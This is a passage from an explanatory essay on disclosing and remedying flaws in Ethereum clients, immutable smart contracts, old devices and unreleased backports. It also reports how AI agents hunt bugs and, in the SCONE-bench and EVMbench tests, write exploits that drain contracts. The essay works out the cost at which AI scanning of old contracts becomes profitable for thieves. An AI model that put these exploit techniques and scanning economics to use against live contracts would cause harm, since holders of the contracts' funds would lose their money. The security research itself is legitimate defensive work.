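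Glamsterdam, an Ethereum upgrade, changes the price of creating and reading stored data. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) warned in August 2026, after a replay of past transactions under the new prices, that a small number of contracts could be affected. ChainSecurity then found a few projects that would become vulnerable. On 22 October, developers postponed the upgrade on Hoodi, a test network, four days before it was due.

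This time developers kept the change, even though somebody had found a vulnerable contract. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that developers on a 26 November call stayed with the existing design and left the date for the main network open. In 2019 they had dropped a change although nobody had found a vulnerable contract. The projects at risk in 2026 have had months of warning, which makes the decision easier to defend, but it will harm any that cannot adapt.

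### The silent fix of 2020

On 15 July 2020, the researcher John Youngseok Yang reported that Geth had handled one memory operation differently from the other clients since November 2019. Five days later, Geth's developers released a one-line fix in version 1.9.17 without telling anyone that it was important.

On 11 November, 114 days after that release, somebody deliberately sent a transaction that triggered the old fault. Geth nodes that had not upgraded split off from the rest of the network. The Ethereum Foundation's *Geth security release* (2020) reports that about 30 blocks were lost on the abandoned side. Infura, a company through which many wallets and applications reach Ethereum, was running an old version and went down.

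Geth's lead developer, Péter Szilágyi, defended the decision not to warn node operators in *Geth v1.9.17 Post Mortem*, published under his username, karalabe (2020). He wrote that operators take weeks or months to install even a scheduled upgrade, so a warning gives attackers a head start. The flaw had gone unnoticed for months and was unlikely to be triggered by accident. Most nodes had upgraded by November, the network survived, and he still thought silence had been right. He added that the team had fixed other consensus flaws over the years without ever publishing them.

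Not all of his readers were persuaded. Dankrad Feist, an Ethereum researcher, largely agreed with the strategy but thought the team should have marked a later release as critical, a week or two after the fix, so that operators would upgrade without learning which change was important. Another commenter suggested quietly telling the largest providers, including Infura. Either step would probably have prevented most of the damage, and Szilágyi partly conceded this. In cryptonewz (2020), a copy of a CoinDesk article, he says he would keep the flaw secret again but that users should have been told an old version was vulnerable.

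Greg Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, objected that the fix had created the split between old and new Geth. He wrote that Bitcoin's developers usually make the dangerous transactions invalid for everyone first and correct the behaviour afterwards, so that outdated nodes stay safe. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, answered that on Ethereum nobody can safely tell in advance whether a transaction will trigger a fault, because what a contract does depends on the state of the chain when it runs. A Zcash developer added that the other clients already followed the specification, and that copying Geth's error into them would have been wrong. Having several clients limits a flaw's reach, but it also rules out the two-step repair that a network with one dominant program can use.

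The same Zcash developer described another remedy. Zcash's main node program shuts itself down about 16 weeks (112 days) after its release, so its developers know when the last vulnerable copy will be gone. A similar rule in Geth, applied from the day the last vulnerable version came out, would have shut down all the vulnerable copies before the split, but it would also have forced operators to upgrade several times a year.

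### Advance notice in 2021

Geth's developers handled another flaw openly in the week of the split. A fault in the Go programming language could crash every Geth node. Go's team announced on 9 November that a fix was coming, Geth's developers told their users on 11 November, and both teams released new versions on 12 November.

On 18 August 2021, Geth's developers announced that a security release would follow on 24 August. The release, version 1.10.8, fixed a consensus flaw but did not explain the attack. On 27 August somebody triggered the flaw, and nodes on older versions split off. Most miners had upgraded, so the correct chain stayed ahead and the network as a whole kept running.

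After the silent fix in 2020, the network went 114 days without an attack, compared with three days after the announced fix in 2021. But operators who were cut off in 2021 had received nine days' notice, while those cut off in 2020 had received none. Neither approach protected people who did not upgrade. The 2021 announcement kept the network safe by getting miners to upgrade within days. Announcing fixes is the better choice now that AI has made silent ones easier to spot.

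After the 2020 split, Geth's developers wrote down a compromise policy. They may still fix a flaw silently, but four to eight weeks after the release they announce that it contained a security fix, and after another four to eight weeks they publish the details. Under this policy, operators would have heard about the 2020 fix between mid-August and mid-September, at least eight weeks before the split. The developers would have published the details by 9 November, two days before the split.

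Szilágyi had opposed going further. ForkLog's *Ethereum developers oppose disclosure of critical vulnerabilities* (2020) reports his view that a list of potential critical flaws could put the network at risk. Developers have also kept the worst flaws secret until an upgrade removed them, as Zcash's company did in 2018. The Ethereum Foundation's *Security* page lists disclosures of two such flaws, from May 2021 and March 2024, and the one disclosed in 2024 had existed for about 18 months.

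### Running AI agents on the protocol

The Foundation now uses AI to look for these flaws. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Foundation's Protocol Security team ran groups of agents (AI models that use tools to carry out a task) on network software, cryptographic code and contracts. The agents worked in parallel without a central coordinator, and each recorded what it was doing in a shared code repository where the others could see it.

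The agents worked in four roles. Some studied the code and wrote testable guesses, for example that a program still relied on a certain field after it should have stopped. Others each took one guess and tried to trigger the failure. A third group reviewed the results and planned the next batch of guesses. A fourth then rechecked every candidate flaw and removed duplicates. A person made the final decision on which flaws were real and which to disclose.

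For every candidate flaw, the team required a description of an entry point that an attacker could reach, the property that should hold, how that property might break and an observable sign of failure. The team also required a program that someone who hadn't written it could use to reproduce the failure against the real code. If the program didn't run, the team did not count the finding, however convincing the report.

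Most candidates failed. They were wrong, duplicates or outside what the team was looking for. Baxevanis describes three errors that kept coming back:

- The program crashed only in a test build, and the version that people actually run carried on.
- The agent had built an internal value by hand that no attacker could produce, because earlier checks would have rejected it.
- In formal verification, the agent had proved a statement that was true whatever the code did.

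A working demonstration was therefore not enough either. The team also checked whether an attacker could reach the flaw on a normally configured node, and compared what an attack would cost the attacker with what it would cost the network.

The account gives no figure more precise than "most" because Baxevanis chose not to publish an acceptance rate, arguing that it would reveal more about the code than about the method. Very few findings held up in mature, heavily audited code, and more did in less explored code. Anthropic's much higher share of real findings is probably not comparable, because it included duplicates, which the Foundation excluded.

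Agents were also poor at finding flaws triggered by several valid steps in the wrong order, which Baxevanis calls the most expensive kind. To find these, the team had agents suggest sequences for a conventional testing tool to run. The agents' weakness is serious because Ethereum nodes exchange long series of valid messages, so an agent's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that a client is safe.

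One of the agents' findings is public. An attacker could remotely crash gossipsub, which consensus clients use to pass messages to each other. According to Unchained, the crash could leave a validator offline until its operator restarted it. ThreatCluster's *Ethereum Foundation Enhances Security with New Protocol Researcher Role* (2026) dates publication of the flaw, CVE-2026-34219, to 31 March, after the fix. Separately written clients can share a component like gossipsub, so a flaw in it could take validators with more than a third of the stake offline even if no single client has that share. Blocks would then stop becoming final.

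Baxevanis concludes that little of the effort went into finding the bugs and most went into telling real ones from plausible but false ones. The Foundation has been looking for help with that. It had just shed 20 percent of its staff, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* (2026). In June it hired the security firm QED to build agents for four clients and the library that contains gossipsub, as QED's *Building Security Agents for the Ethereum Protocol* (2026) announced. In August it advertised for a researcher to combine AI tools with manual audits.

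### The Nethermind flaw

Outsiders are also using AI to find flaws in clients. In February 2026 the security company Octane announced that its AI had found one in Nethermind. ForkLog's *AI Audit Uncovers Critical Bug in Ethereum Client* (2026) traces the flaw to a missing check on transactions that carry large pieces of data, and quotes Octane's estimate that the flaw could have stopped 38 percent of validators from producing blocks on their own machines. Nethermind's developers fixed it through the Foundation's bug bounty, and nobody is known to have exploited the flaw.

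An attack using this flaw would have left gaps in the chain and slowed transactions, but blocks would probably have kept becoming final, even though the 38 percent share is above one-third. The flaw affected only the making of blocks, and a validator who misses a turn to make a block can still vote on blocks made by others. The Foundation rated the flaw high-severity and paid $50,000, the maximum for that rating. ForkLog calls this the maximum reward, but critical flaws could earn five times as much.

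Fusaka, the upgrade before Glamsterdam, introduced the flaw. For every upgrade, all the client teams write new code for the same rules at the same time, so a careful search is most useful then.

### One finding, eleven clients

When a flaw is found in one Ethereum client, the others must be checked for it too. According to the Ethereum Foundation (2023), once it validates a report submitted through its bounty, it tells the affected teams and helps check all the clients for the flaw. The bounty now covers five execution clients and six consensus clients, which can be paired in 30 ways.

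Suppose a finder has a transaction that makes one execution client calculate a wrong balance. The Foundation can run the same transaction through the other four on a small private network and compare the results. If only the first client is wrong, its team can fix it alone, and the client's share of the stake determines how urgent the fix is. If two clients make the same mistake, their teams should release together, because attackers could use either patch to find the flaw in the other client. If all five give the same result but it differs from the specification, fixing only one would split it from the rest. The teams then have to change their clients at the same moment, or correct the specification to match the clients.

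The Foundation can arrange this among the teams but not among node operators. Its bounty rules help keep a flaw confidential, because a finder who publishes it or tells anyone else without prior agreement loses the reward.

### Charging for reports

curl answered the flood of AI reports by ending its rewards. The Ethereum Foundation raised them and made reporting harder. In March 2026 it lifted the top reward from $250,000 to $1 million, according to BitcoinWorld's *Ethereum Foundation Bug Bounty Skyrockets to $1 Million in Unprecedented Security Move* (2026). Anyone who reports a flaw must now first destroy a small amount of ether, which the Foundation does not refund. The Ethereum Foundation blames slower replies on a "large increase in reports", and it discards reports without a working demonstration and sends no answer.

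The Ethereum Foundation has also written instructions for the AI agents that help people prepare reports. For a flaw in a client, it wants a demonstration on a local network or a reproducible test of how the client processes transactions. It rejects reports that rest only on unit tests, which check one piece of code in isolation, because these tests miss how clients interact and how the network defends itself. It also rejects reports of flaws that need an impossible starting point, such as a network with no validators. The Foundation's own agents make much the same errors.

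A fee for each report costs an honest finder little but adds up for somebody who sends hundreds of unchecked ones. It suits a programme that pays well, but a volunteer project with no rewards would probably just lose reports if it charged for them.

The Foundation has also tried to encourage people to look for flaws in the next upgrade, Glamsterdam, before it reaches the main network. Its *Program Bug Bounty* page sets special rates for flaws specific to that upgrade. Reports earned half the normal reward until the upgrade reached Sepolia, the first test network, on 6 October. They earn double from a day later until it reaches Hoodi, then one and a half times the normal reward until a week before the main launch. The postponement of the upgrade on Hoodi has extended the double-reward period from about 19 days to 69.

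The bounty rate depends on when a flaw is reported, regardless of when it was found. Somebody who found a high-severity flaw in September could have earned up to $25,000 by reporting it then, or up to $100,000 by waiting a few weeks. Waiting was risky because the Foundation pays nothing for a flaw that somebody else has already reported, and that risk grows as more people run the same models over the same code. The delay exposed no real money, but it left the client teams less time to fix any flaws that finders held back.

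## What can be done when the code on a blockchain cannot be changed?

The teams that write Ethereum's clients can publish a new version and wait for operators to install it. An immutable contract cannot be updated, though it may hold other people's money for as long as the blockchain exists.

In October 2025, researchers on a project run by Anthropic and the training programme MATS had trouble reporting a flaw in a live contract. Xiao, Killian and colleagues had set two AI agents to examine 2,849 recently deployed contracts in simulation, and both agents found the same two previously unknown flaws. One was in a token contract, where a function meant only to estimate rewards also credited the caller with tokens. The researchers wrote to the developers using contact details in the source code but got no reply. They then turned to the Security Alliance (SEAL), a non-profit that responds to cryptocurrency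 emergencies. While they were arranging a rescue, an anonymous white-hat hacker recovered all the money at risk and returned it to its owners.

The other contract let outsiders collect fees that belonged to its users, and the researchers found no way to contact its developer. Four days after the agents found the flaw, a thief found it too and took about $1,000.

In both cases a stranger acted before the finders could. Two cases are too few to estimate how often other people rediscover such flaws. The token's flaw had gone unused for months, although a thief could have made nearly $19,000 from it in June. The timing may be chance, or other people may have started running similar scans that autumn.

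A disclosure deadline would not have helped, because it works only if the developer responds and can change the code. Five options remain, each requiring something the finder may not have.

| Option | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Private warning to large holders | A way to identify and reach them |
| Public call to withdraw | Users who hear it and act before a thief works out the flaw |
| Pause or upgrade | A function that the author built in beforehand, and someone ready to use it |
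| White-hat rescue | Skill, speed, and a way to return the money to its owners |
| Change to the chain's history | Agreement across the network, and money that is still within reach |

### Warning the users

Anyone can see how much money each blockchain address holds, but not who owns it. A finder may know that one address has $5 million in a flawed contract and still be unable to contact its owner. Private warnings work better when the large holders are known organisations, like the two projects that Zcash's company warned in 2018.

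A private warning can also shift the loss onto people who did not get it. Suppose a shared pool holds $100 million, one investor owns $40 million of it, and a thief can take $50 million before somebody stops the theft. Without a warning, everyone loses half. If a warning lets the large investor withdraw first, the thief takes $50 million of the remaining $60 million, and the small investors lose 83 percent. If the thief could have emptied the pool anyway, the warning saves $40 million and the small investors lose no more than they would have without it. The finder usually can't know which will happen.

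The Ethereum Foundation's December 2026 warning about the elliptic curve BN254 was also a public call to withdraw funds. Tornado Cash, which mixes deposits so that outsiders cannot match them with withdrawals, relies on the curve, and nobody can change its contracts. It held about $491 million at the time, according to White's *Assume it's cooked*. Two other privacy tools that use the curve, Railgun and Privacy Pools, held about $87 million and $9 million.

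The Ethereum Foundation could hardly have warned the large depositors privately, because Tornado Cash exists to hide who they are. It told users to withdraw over the coming weeks, adding "do not panic and do not rush", but did not explain the weakness or the cost of an attack. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Foundation, said more bluntly that there was a "material chance" that somebody could drain Tornado Cash with one forged proof, at a cost far below the amount deposited. The Foundation said that today's computers are enough for an attack (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*).

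Drake's estimate is hard to reconcile with the advice not to rush. If a thief empties the pool, only people who have already left keep their money. Leaving in a crowd does reduce privacy, since deposits hide among one another and a nearly empty pool hides very little. But a depositor who believes Drake should probably accept less privacy and leave early. Withholding the method still helps, because an attacker who knows only which curve is weak must still solve a hard mathematical problem, whereas one who has a hint about a coding mistake may find it in an evening.

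### Switches built in beforehand

Developers can prepare for mistakes by including a pause function, which lets chosen people stop a contract, or a way to upgrade it. To make a program upgradeable, they usually split it into two contracts. The first permanently holds the money and passes each request to the second, which contains the rules. The owner can replace the rules by pointing the first contract to a new address. Many developers add a delay before new rules take effect so that users who dislike them can leave, but during a security repair the delay also gives attackers time to study the fix.

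A pause also has to happen before the stolen money leaves the network. In early December 2026, an attacker forged a price update on Hydration, a blockchain for trading and lending, and borrowed against collateral that the system then valued at billions of dollars. Hydration paused its whole network, but by White's account the attacker moved 361 ether and 1.35 million units of a dollar-based token to Ethereum. At that week's prices, this was most of the $2.23 million stolen.

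*AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (Schneier, 2025) calls smart contracts "a dumb idea" because a human process is a security feature. A pause or upgrade function restores some of that process, but thieves can deceive the people who control the function. According to *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (The Block, 2026), the security company Blockaid said that attackers used LinkedIn to compromise signers, the people who must jointly approve a transaction, in two of the four largest cryptocurrency thefts in the first half of 2026. North Korean hackers took $285 million from the project Drift and $292 million from another project, KelpDAO.

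The best compromise is probably a key that can pause a contract but cannot move its money or change its rules, with each pause expiring automatically. Someone who stole the key could disrupt the contract but not take the funds.

### Taking the money first

On 19 July 2017 a thief took about 153,000 ether, then worth some $30 million, from three wallets built on a contract by the company Parity. The contract let several people control money jointly, but a flaw in it let an outsider take over a wallet. Hundreds of other wallets had the same flaw. Without waiting for the owners to read Parity's warning, a group of volunteers used the flaw to empty the remaining wallets, which held about 377,000 ether and many other tokens. They then set up a repaired wallet for each owner and returned the money.

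The theft had already exposed the flaw, so the volunteers revealed little by using it. They could also see which wallet each sum came from, whereas someone who rescued the money in Tornado Cash would hold $491 million without knowing whose it was.

A less orderly rescue followed in August 2022, when attackers exploited Nomad, a bridge (a service that moves assets between blockchains). People using more than 300 addresses joined in, and together they drained over $186 million. *Safe Harbor* (2024), by Security Alliance (SEAL), explains that some of them were white hats who took money to keep it from thieves. Early members of SEAL helped Nomad recover $38.8 million from these white hats, about a fifth of the total. Until the white hats returned the money, outsiders had little way to tell them from the thieves.

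Even after money comes back, it can be unclear whether the people who took it were rescuers or thieves. In September 2026 somebody took 3,998.5 bitcoins, about $320 million, from Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin. White's *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network* reported that the transaction carried the message "we are whitehats. contact us on chain". The Hacker News' *Liquid Hackers Return 3,400 Bitcoin Taken via Elements Bug* (2026) reported that the takers had returned 3,400 bitcoins and still held 598.5, worth about $47 million. That is 15 percent of what they took. A reward is hard to distinguish from a ransom when the rescuer sets it without the owners' agreement.

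### Changing the chain's history

In 2016 an investment fund called The DAO, which ran as a contract on Ethereum, held about 14 percent of all ether. On 9 June a programmer publicly described the type of flaw it had, and three days later one of the fund's creators assured investors that their money was safe. Changing the fund's code would have required a two-week vote. On 17 June an attacker began to drain the fund and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

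The fund's own rules locked the stolen ether in a separate account for several weeks, which gave people time to argue. Meanwhile, volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining money away from the attacker. Developers first proposed a soft fork to block the thief's transactions, but dropped it after researchers found that it would let anyone swamp miners with useless work. On 20 July most of the network adopted a hard fork that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority rejected the change and kept the original chain, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. In January 2026 the fund's successor pledged more than 75,000 leftover ether, about $116 million, to Ethereum security work (Harrison, 2026, *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave*).

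Parity's users later asked for similar help and did not get it. After the July 2017 theft, Parity had released new wallet code that kept the rules for every new wallet in one shared contract. On 6 November a user took control of that contract, apparently by accident, and destroyed it. This froze 587 wallets holding about 514,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million. In August a contributor had suggested a change that would have prevented this, but Parity considered it a convenience and planned to make it later.

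In April 2018 a Parity developer proposed a change to Ethereum that would restore the destroyed contract. Holders of about 55 percent of the ether counted in an informal vote opposed it, and Parity said it would not split the network over the proposal. The frozen sum was about half a percent of all ether, whereas The DAO's thief had taken more than 4 percent. There was also no deadline, because no thief was about to spend the frozen ether. By 2018 a hard fork had already divided the community, and opponents feared that each new accident would bring another request like this one.

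Changing the chain therefore takes a loss large enough to worry people who did not suffer it, and money that stays where it is while they decide. Other networks still do something similar. In 2026 somebody spent $20,200 on voting tokens for Neutron, a blockchain that was winding down, and used them to take control of two applications holding $9.5 million. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that validators then paused the connected Cosmos Hub network for about 24 hours and moved some 1.73 million ATOM, its currency, from the attacker's wallet to one controlled by a group of validator companies. The attacker still escaped with $1.8 million. Validators can move money quickly by agreement, but users have to trust that they will only take it from thieves.

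### Permission agreed in advance

A prosecutor could treat a white-hat rescue as theft or computer misuse, and an owner could sue over anything lost in the process. A careful researcher who sees a theft in progress may therefore do nothing. SEAL's Safe Harbor agreement is meant to remove some of this risk by getting consent to rescues in advance.

The community that governs an application (called a protocol) adopts the agreement through its usual procedure and publishes which contracts it covers, where rescuers should send the money and what they will earn. Users accept the agreement through the website's terms of service, as the lawyers Pettigrove and Bacina explain, and rescuers accept it by acting under it. The protocol and its users give up the right to sue a rescuer who followed the rules, and promise not to complain about the rescuer to the government.

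The 2023 *Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement & Related Materials* permits a rescue only if someone else has already started the attack. The rescuer must have been unable to report the flaw in the ordinary way, must reasonably expect to reduce the total loss, and must have the experience to do it safely. Rescuers may not send the transaction through the public queue, where someone else could copy it and act first. The agreement also covers people whose automated trading programs have copied an attack without their knowledge, as long as they start returning the money once they notice.

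The default reward is 10 percent of the money available to return. Under the current terms on Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor* page, the reward is capped at $1 million and the rescuer must return the funds within 72 hours. The people who took Liquid's money would have earned at most $1 million under these terms, a small fraction of what they kept. If a protocol refuses to pay, the default remedy is arbitration in Singapore.

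The agreement does not bind governments, so a prosecutor can still bring a case. It may also be hard to enforce against a user who sent money straight to the contract and never saw the website. In June 2024, SEAL announced a legal defence fund that pays legal fees for white hats who qualify.

By the Security Alliance's count, 29 protocols that together hold more than $20 billion have adopted the Safe Harbor agreement. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) puts the total held in smart contracts at over $100 billion, so the agreement covers perhaps a fifth of it. The adopters the Security Alliance names include large protocols such as Uniswap, PancakeSwap and Balancer. A forgotten token from an anonymous developer is unlikely to have a governing community that could adopt the agreement.

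Requiring an attack to be under way is sensible, because otherwise anyone could break into a contract, keep 10 percent and claim it was a rescue. But the requirement excludes the case that AI makes common, where someone finds a flaw that no thief has used. As far as anyone knows, nobody had yet attacked the token whose holders a white hat saved in 2025, so the agreement would not have protected that white hat.

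### What AI agents can do to a contract

Xiao and colleagues ran their scan after building SCONE-bench, a test made from 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets the contract's source code and a private copy of the blockchain from a chosen moment. It has an hour to write a working exploit, and it succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 units of the chain's own currency. Ten models had eight attempts at each contract. Together they exploited 207 contracts, or 51 percent, taking $550.1 million in simulated money.

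Those models' training data could have included accounts of many of the thefts, so the researchers also looked separately at thefts that happened after that data ended. In that group, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of 34 contracts, or 56 percent, worth up to $4.6 million. The best model a year earlier had exploited 2 percent.

The researchers also estimated that the takings doubled every 1.3 months, but this estimate depends heavily on when a model first exploited two contracts that account for 92 percent of the $4.6 million. The rise in the share of contracts exploited is better evidence. Every contract in the benchmark has a known flaw, so the results do not show how often an agent would succeed against a contract chosen at random.

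EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm and published in February 2026, separately tests how well AI agents find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts. It uses 117 serious flaws from 40 audits. In the finding test, an agent must report the flaws that human auditors reported. In the repair test, it must remove a flaw without breaking the contract's other functions, and in the exploit test, it must drain the contract on an isolated test chain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent at exploiting, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5, which was released about six months earlier.

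Agents did worse at finding and repairing flaws. OpenAI says they sometimes stopped looking after finding one flaw, and struggled to remove subtle flaws without breaking anything else. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes the benchmark's conclusion that discovery is "the primary bottleneck". Weak discovery hurts defenders more than thieves, because a defender who stops after one flaw may leave others in place. The discovery scores may be too low, however, because the grading can't reliably recognise real flaws that the human auditors missed.

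### Old contracts with little money in them

Checking all 2,849 contracts once with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 each. The two flaws together were worth $3,694, so an attacker would have made a profit of $218. That profit is small, but it would grow quickly as the cost of checking falls.

Scanning contracts is profitable if the average yield from a contract the agent can exploit, multiplied by the share of contracts it can exploit, exceeds the cost of scanning one contract. In this experiment the agent could exploit 2 of 2,849 contracts, or about 0.07 percent, so an attacker would break even if those contracts yielded an average of $1,738. Xiao and colleagues found that the tokens a model needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70 percent over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of a scan fell as much, the break-even average would drop to about $520, and after another fall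 of the same size to about $155. Attackers could also be more selective than the researchers, who only roughly filtered out contracts that were unlikely to be vulnerable.

A rescuer who earns 10 percent of the money saved would need flawed contracts to hold about $17,400 on average to break even on scanning, ten times the roughly $1,740 a thief would need. Between those two amounts, only thieves have a financial reason to scan. Somebody might still scan out of public spirit, but they would then need hours to find an owner and plan a rescue, which could cost more than the contract holds.

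Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) counts 33 attacks on outdated tokens and old contracts on one network, BNB Chain, in the first half of 2026. Each caused a loss of between $10,000 and several hundred thousand dollars. Beosin, a security company, attributes such attacks to thieves who use AI to scan obsolete contracts in bulk. According to an article carried by LCX, CertiK, another security company, counted 73 thefts in the same period that used flaws in code at least a year old. It counted 45 in all of 2025, so the rate more than tripled.

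Neither count proves that AI caused the increase. CertiK's Natalie Newson said it is difficult to prove whether a thief used AI, so she relies on circumstantial signs such as the rise in attacks on old code. Thefts also rose overall. Blockaid verified more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so part of the increase may not be specific to old contracts.

Rescuers would struggle to cover these contracts even if the law allowed it. In one week in November, SEAL's contributors worked on 85 cases with losses of over $38 million. At the time, SEAL was seeking $370,000 for three of its projects and had received $206 after two months. Harrison reports that publicity raised the total to about $47,000.

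Someone who finds flaws in a thousand abandoned contracts has no good way to disclose them. Publishing the list would help thieves before it helped owners, and the same flaw often exists in many contracts. In one SCONE-bench task, Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million and GPT-5 took $1.12 million, because Opus 4.5 attacked many contracts that shared a flaw. Keeping the list secret leaves the money for the next person who scans the contracts to steal. The easiest protection is for owners to withdraw money from old contracts they no longer use, without waiting for a warning they may never get.

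### Checking before deployment

Developers can fix flaws in an immutable contract only before they deploy it. SCONE-bench's software lets them scan the contract with the same kind of agent an attacker would use, which is an obvious step at about a dollar per scan. A clean result is reassuring only about today's models, and attackers will be able to use later models on the same code.

Audits add human judgment, either from outside specialists who review the code or from public competitions that pay many reviewers for the flaws they find. Most of the serious flaws in EVMbench came from such competitions. But reviewers also miss dangerous mistakes. Several firms had audited Balancer, an exchange, before a thief used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from it in November 2025.

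A machine-checked proof can rule out a whole class of mistakes. The code's author, or an AI model, states a property in mathematical form and proves that the code has it for every permitted input. A small, trusted program then checks each step of the proof. For the token in the 2025 scan, a useful property would have been "calling the estimate function changes nobody's balance". That statement was false, so an attempt to prove it would have failed and exposed the flaw before anyone put money in.

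Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Smart contracts are a promising target for the same method, since most are short.

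A proof covers only the property somebody wrote down, under the assumptions they made. One of the October results shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover longer inputs, multiple threads, or whether the library calculates the right answer. Similarly, a contract's author can prove that balances always add up but forget to state who may withdraw funds.

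Other dangers come from outside the code. Hydration's attacker supplied a false price, and a proof that loans never exceed the value of their collateral would still hold if the price were wrong. Neutron's attacker bought enough votes to take control under the existing rules. Upgrades such as Glamsterdam can change the prices that a contract relies on. Even if every line of Tornado Cash's code had been proved correct on the assumption that nobody can forge a proof on BN254, its users would still have had to withdraw.

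## How are weaknesses handled in old devices and shared standards?

People with money in a flawed immutable contract can protect themselves only by moving it. Similarly, no patch will fully solve the problem for owners of unsupported devices or users of a weak cryptographic standard, so they have to switch to something else, which can take years.

### Versions that nobody repairs

Most software projects stop fixing a version when it reaches its end of life, but people may go on using it for years, as the owners of many websites did with retired versions of PHP. A flaw in the current version often exists in the old one too, so attackers can use the fix to find the flaw in software that will never be repaired. Maintainers rarely test retired versions, so an advisory's list of affected versions may start with the oldest supported one, and somebody running an earlier version may wrongly conclude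 that they are safe.

Copies of old software inside devices are harder to find. A home router may contain the Linux kernel, a web server and an encryption library, all several years old when the owner buys it. The owner usually doesn't know which components are inside, and the developers of those components don't know which routers use them. A fix has to pass from each project to the chip maker that supplied the software kit, then to the router's manufacturer, and finally to the owner. If any of them has lost interest or gone out of business, the fix stops there.

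From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep a list of the main software components in each new product and to support the product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. Most devices already on sale fall outside these rules.

A manufacturer that still exists can make an exception and patch a product it no longer supports. Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in 2014 but released a free patch for it in May 2017, during the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. Users of supported versions had received a patch two months earlier.

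If nobody will write a fix, the finder can still publicly warn that the device is unsafe, advise owners to replace it, and explain how to reduce the risk until then, for example by switching off remote administration. The finder has good reason to withhold the technical details for much longer than 90 days, since the devices still in use will stay vulnerable. Without those details, owners may ignore the warning because nobody can check it, so the finder should get CISA or another government coordinator to confirm it.

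### Fixes that never reach a release

Some users of supported software are also stuck with a known flaw. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, looks for "backport gaps", in which maintainers fix a flaw in a project's main code but never add the fix to the latest released version. Most users install releases, so they remain vulnerable while anyone can read the fix. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi explains that the maintainers usually know they are fixing a security flaw and often include the security advisory's number in the change.

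Nisimi blames how small projects work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so somebody has to copy each fix to those versions by hand or build a tool to do it. Many maintainers prefer to spend their time on features. Others have set up a label that should trigger the copying, but they forget to apply the label or it doesn't work.

These gaps used to be very hard to find and are now easy. Nisimi runs an automated scan for them and says it has returned thousands of results. Some are probably harmless, as many automated findings are, but the gaps affect well-known projects and attackers can run the same scan.

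An embargo can hide very little here because the fix is already public. A private report still makes sense because it doesn't tell attackers which projects to look at, but a few days should be enough when the maintainer only has to copy an existing change and publish a release. Finders should count a flaw as fixed only when a release contains the fix. In GitHub and Microsoft's pilot, only 14 of the 55 fixes had been released by mid-November. The other 41 may have been waiting for the next release, but until it came out, their users had the same problem as Nisimi's.

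### Repairing other people's machines

When owners don't install fixes, somebody else could do it for them. This is easier when operators have lost access to their own machines, a case OpenAI left open in October, because whoever is responsible for the machine has agreed. But Zorz reports that OpenAI also sketched a permanent scan of the whole internet that would either alert site owners or patch their systems itself, and patching would mean changing strangers' machines.

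In early 2021 hackers broke into many thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells, small programs that let them return later. Installing Microsoft's patch did not remove these programs. That April, a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete web shells from hundreds of servers in the United States without asking the owners first. The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malicious software, and it tried to notify the owners afterwards.

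In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had cleaned up hundreds of routers in homes and small offices. A Chinese state hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had been using them to disguise its attacks on American infrastructure. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received updates. The FBI tested its commands on the same models, deleted the malicious software and blocked the routers from reconnecting to the hackers. But restarting a router undid the block, and there was no patch for the FBI to install, so the owners still needed new routers.

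The legal objection to going further is strong. Entering a computer without permission can be a crime even if the intruder repairs it. Since December 2016 a US federal rule has let one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers across the country when the damaged machines are in at least five court districts. The rule doesn't cover a machine that is merely vulnerable, and an American judge can't authorise changes to a machine in Brazil. Supporters can reply that legislators could write a new law, and that the owner's consent shouldn't be the only consideration because hijacked routers harm other people.

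Safety problems are harder to solve by legislation. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that removed another worm from Windows computers and installed Microsoft's patch. It generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks. A badly timed restart does little harm to a home router but could be dangerous for a machine in a hospital or factory, and someone patching remotely may not know which kind of device they are restarting. The FBI's careful testing in 2024 is the best example of how to reduce these risks, but the FBI had only a few device models to test. AI could write patches for thousands of device models, but somebody would still have to test each patch on the real hardware.

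A permanent patching service would also need a way into every machine it repairs. Anyone who broke into the service could take over those machines, and owners would have trouble telling its repairs from an attack.

The alerting half of OpenAI's idea has fewer problems and already exists in part. The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation scans the internet daily and sends free reports to network operators. The weak point is that a warning to an internet provider helps a household only if the provider passes it on and the household acts. Alerts should still be the normal response. Court-approved changes should be kept for machines that attackers already control, and made only if they are tested and easy to undo.

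### Two earlier weaknesses in shared standards

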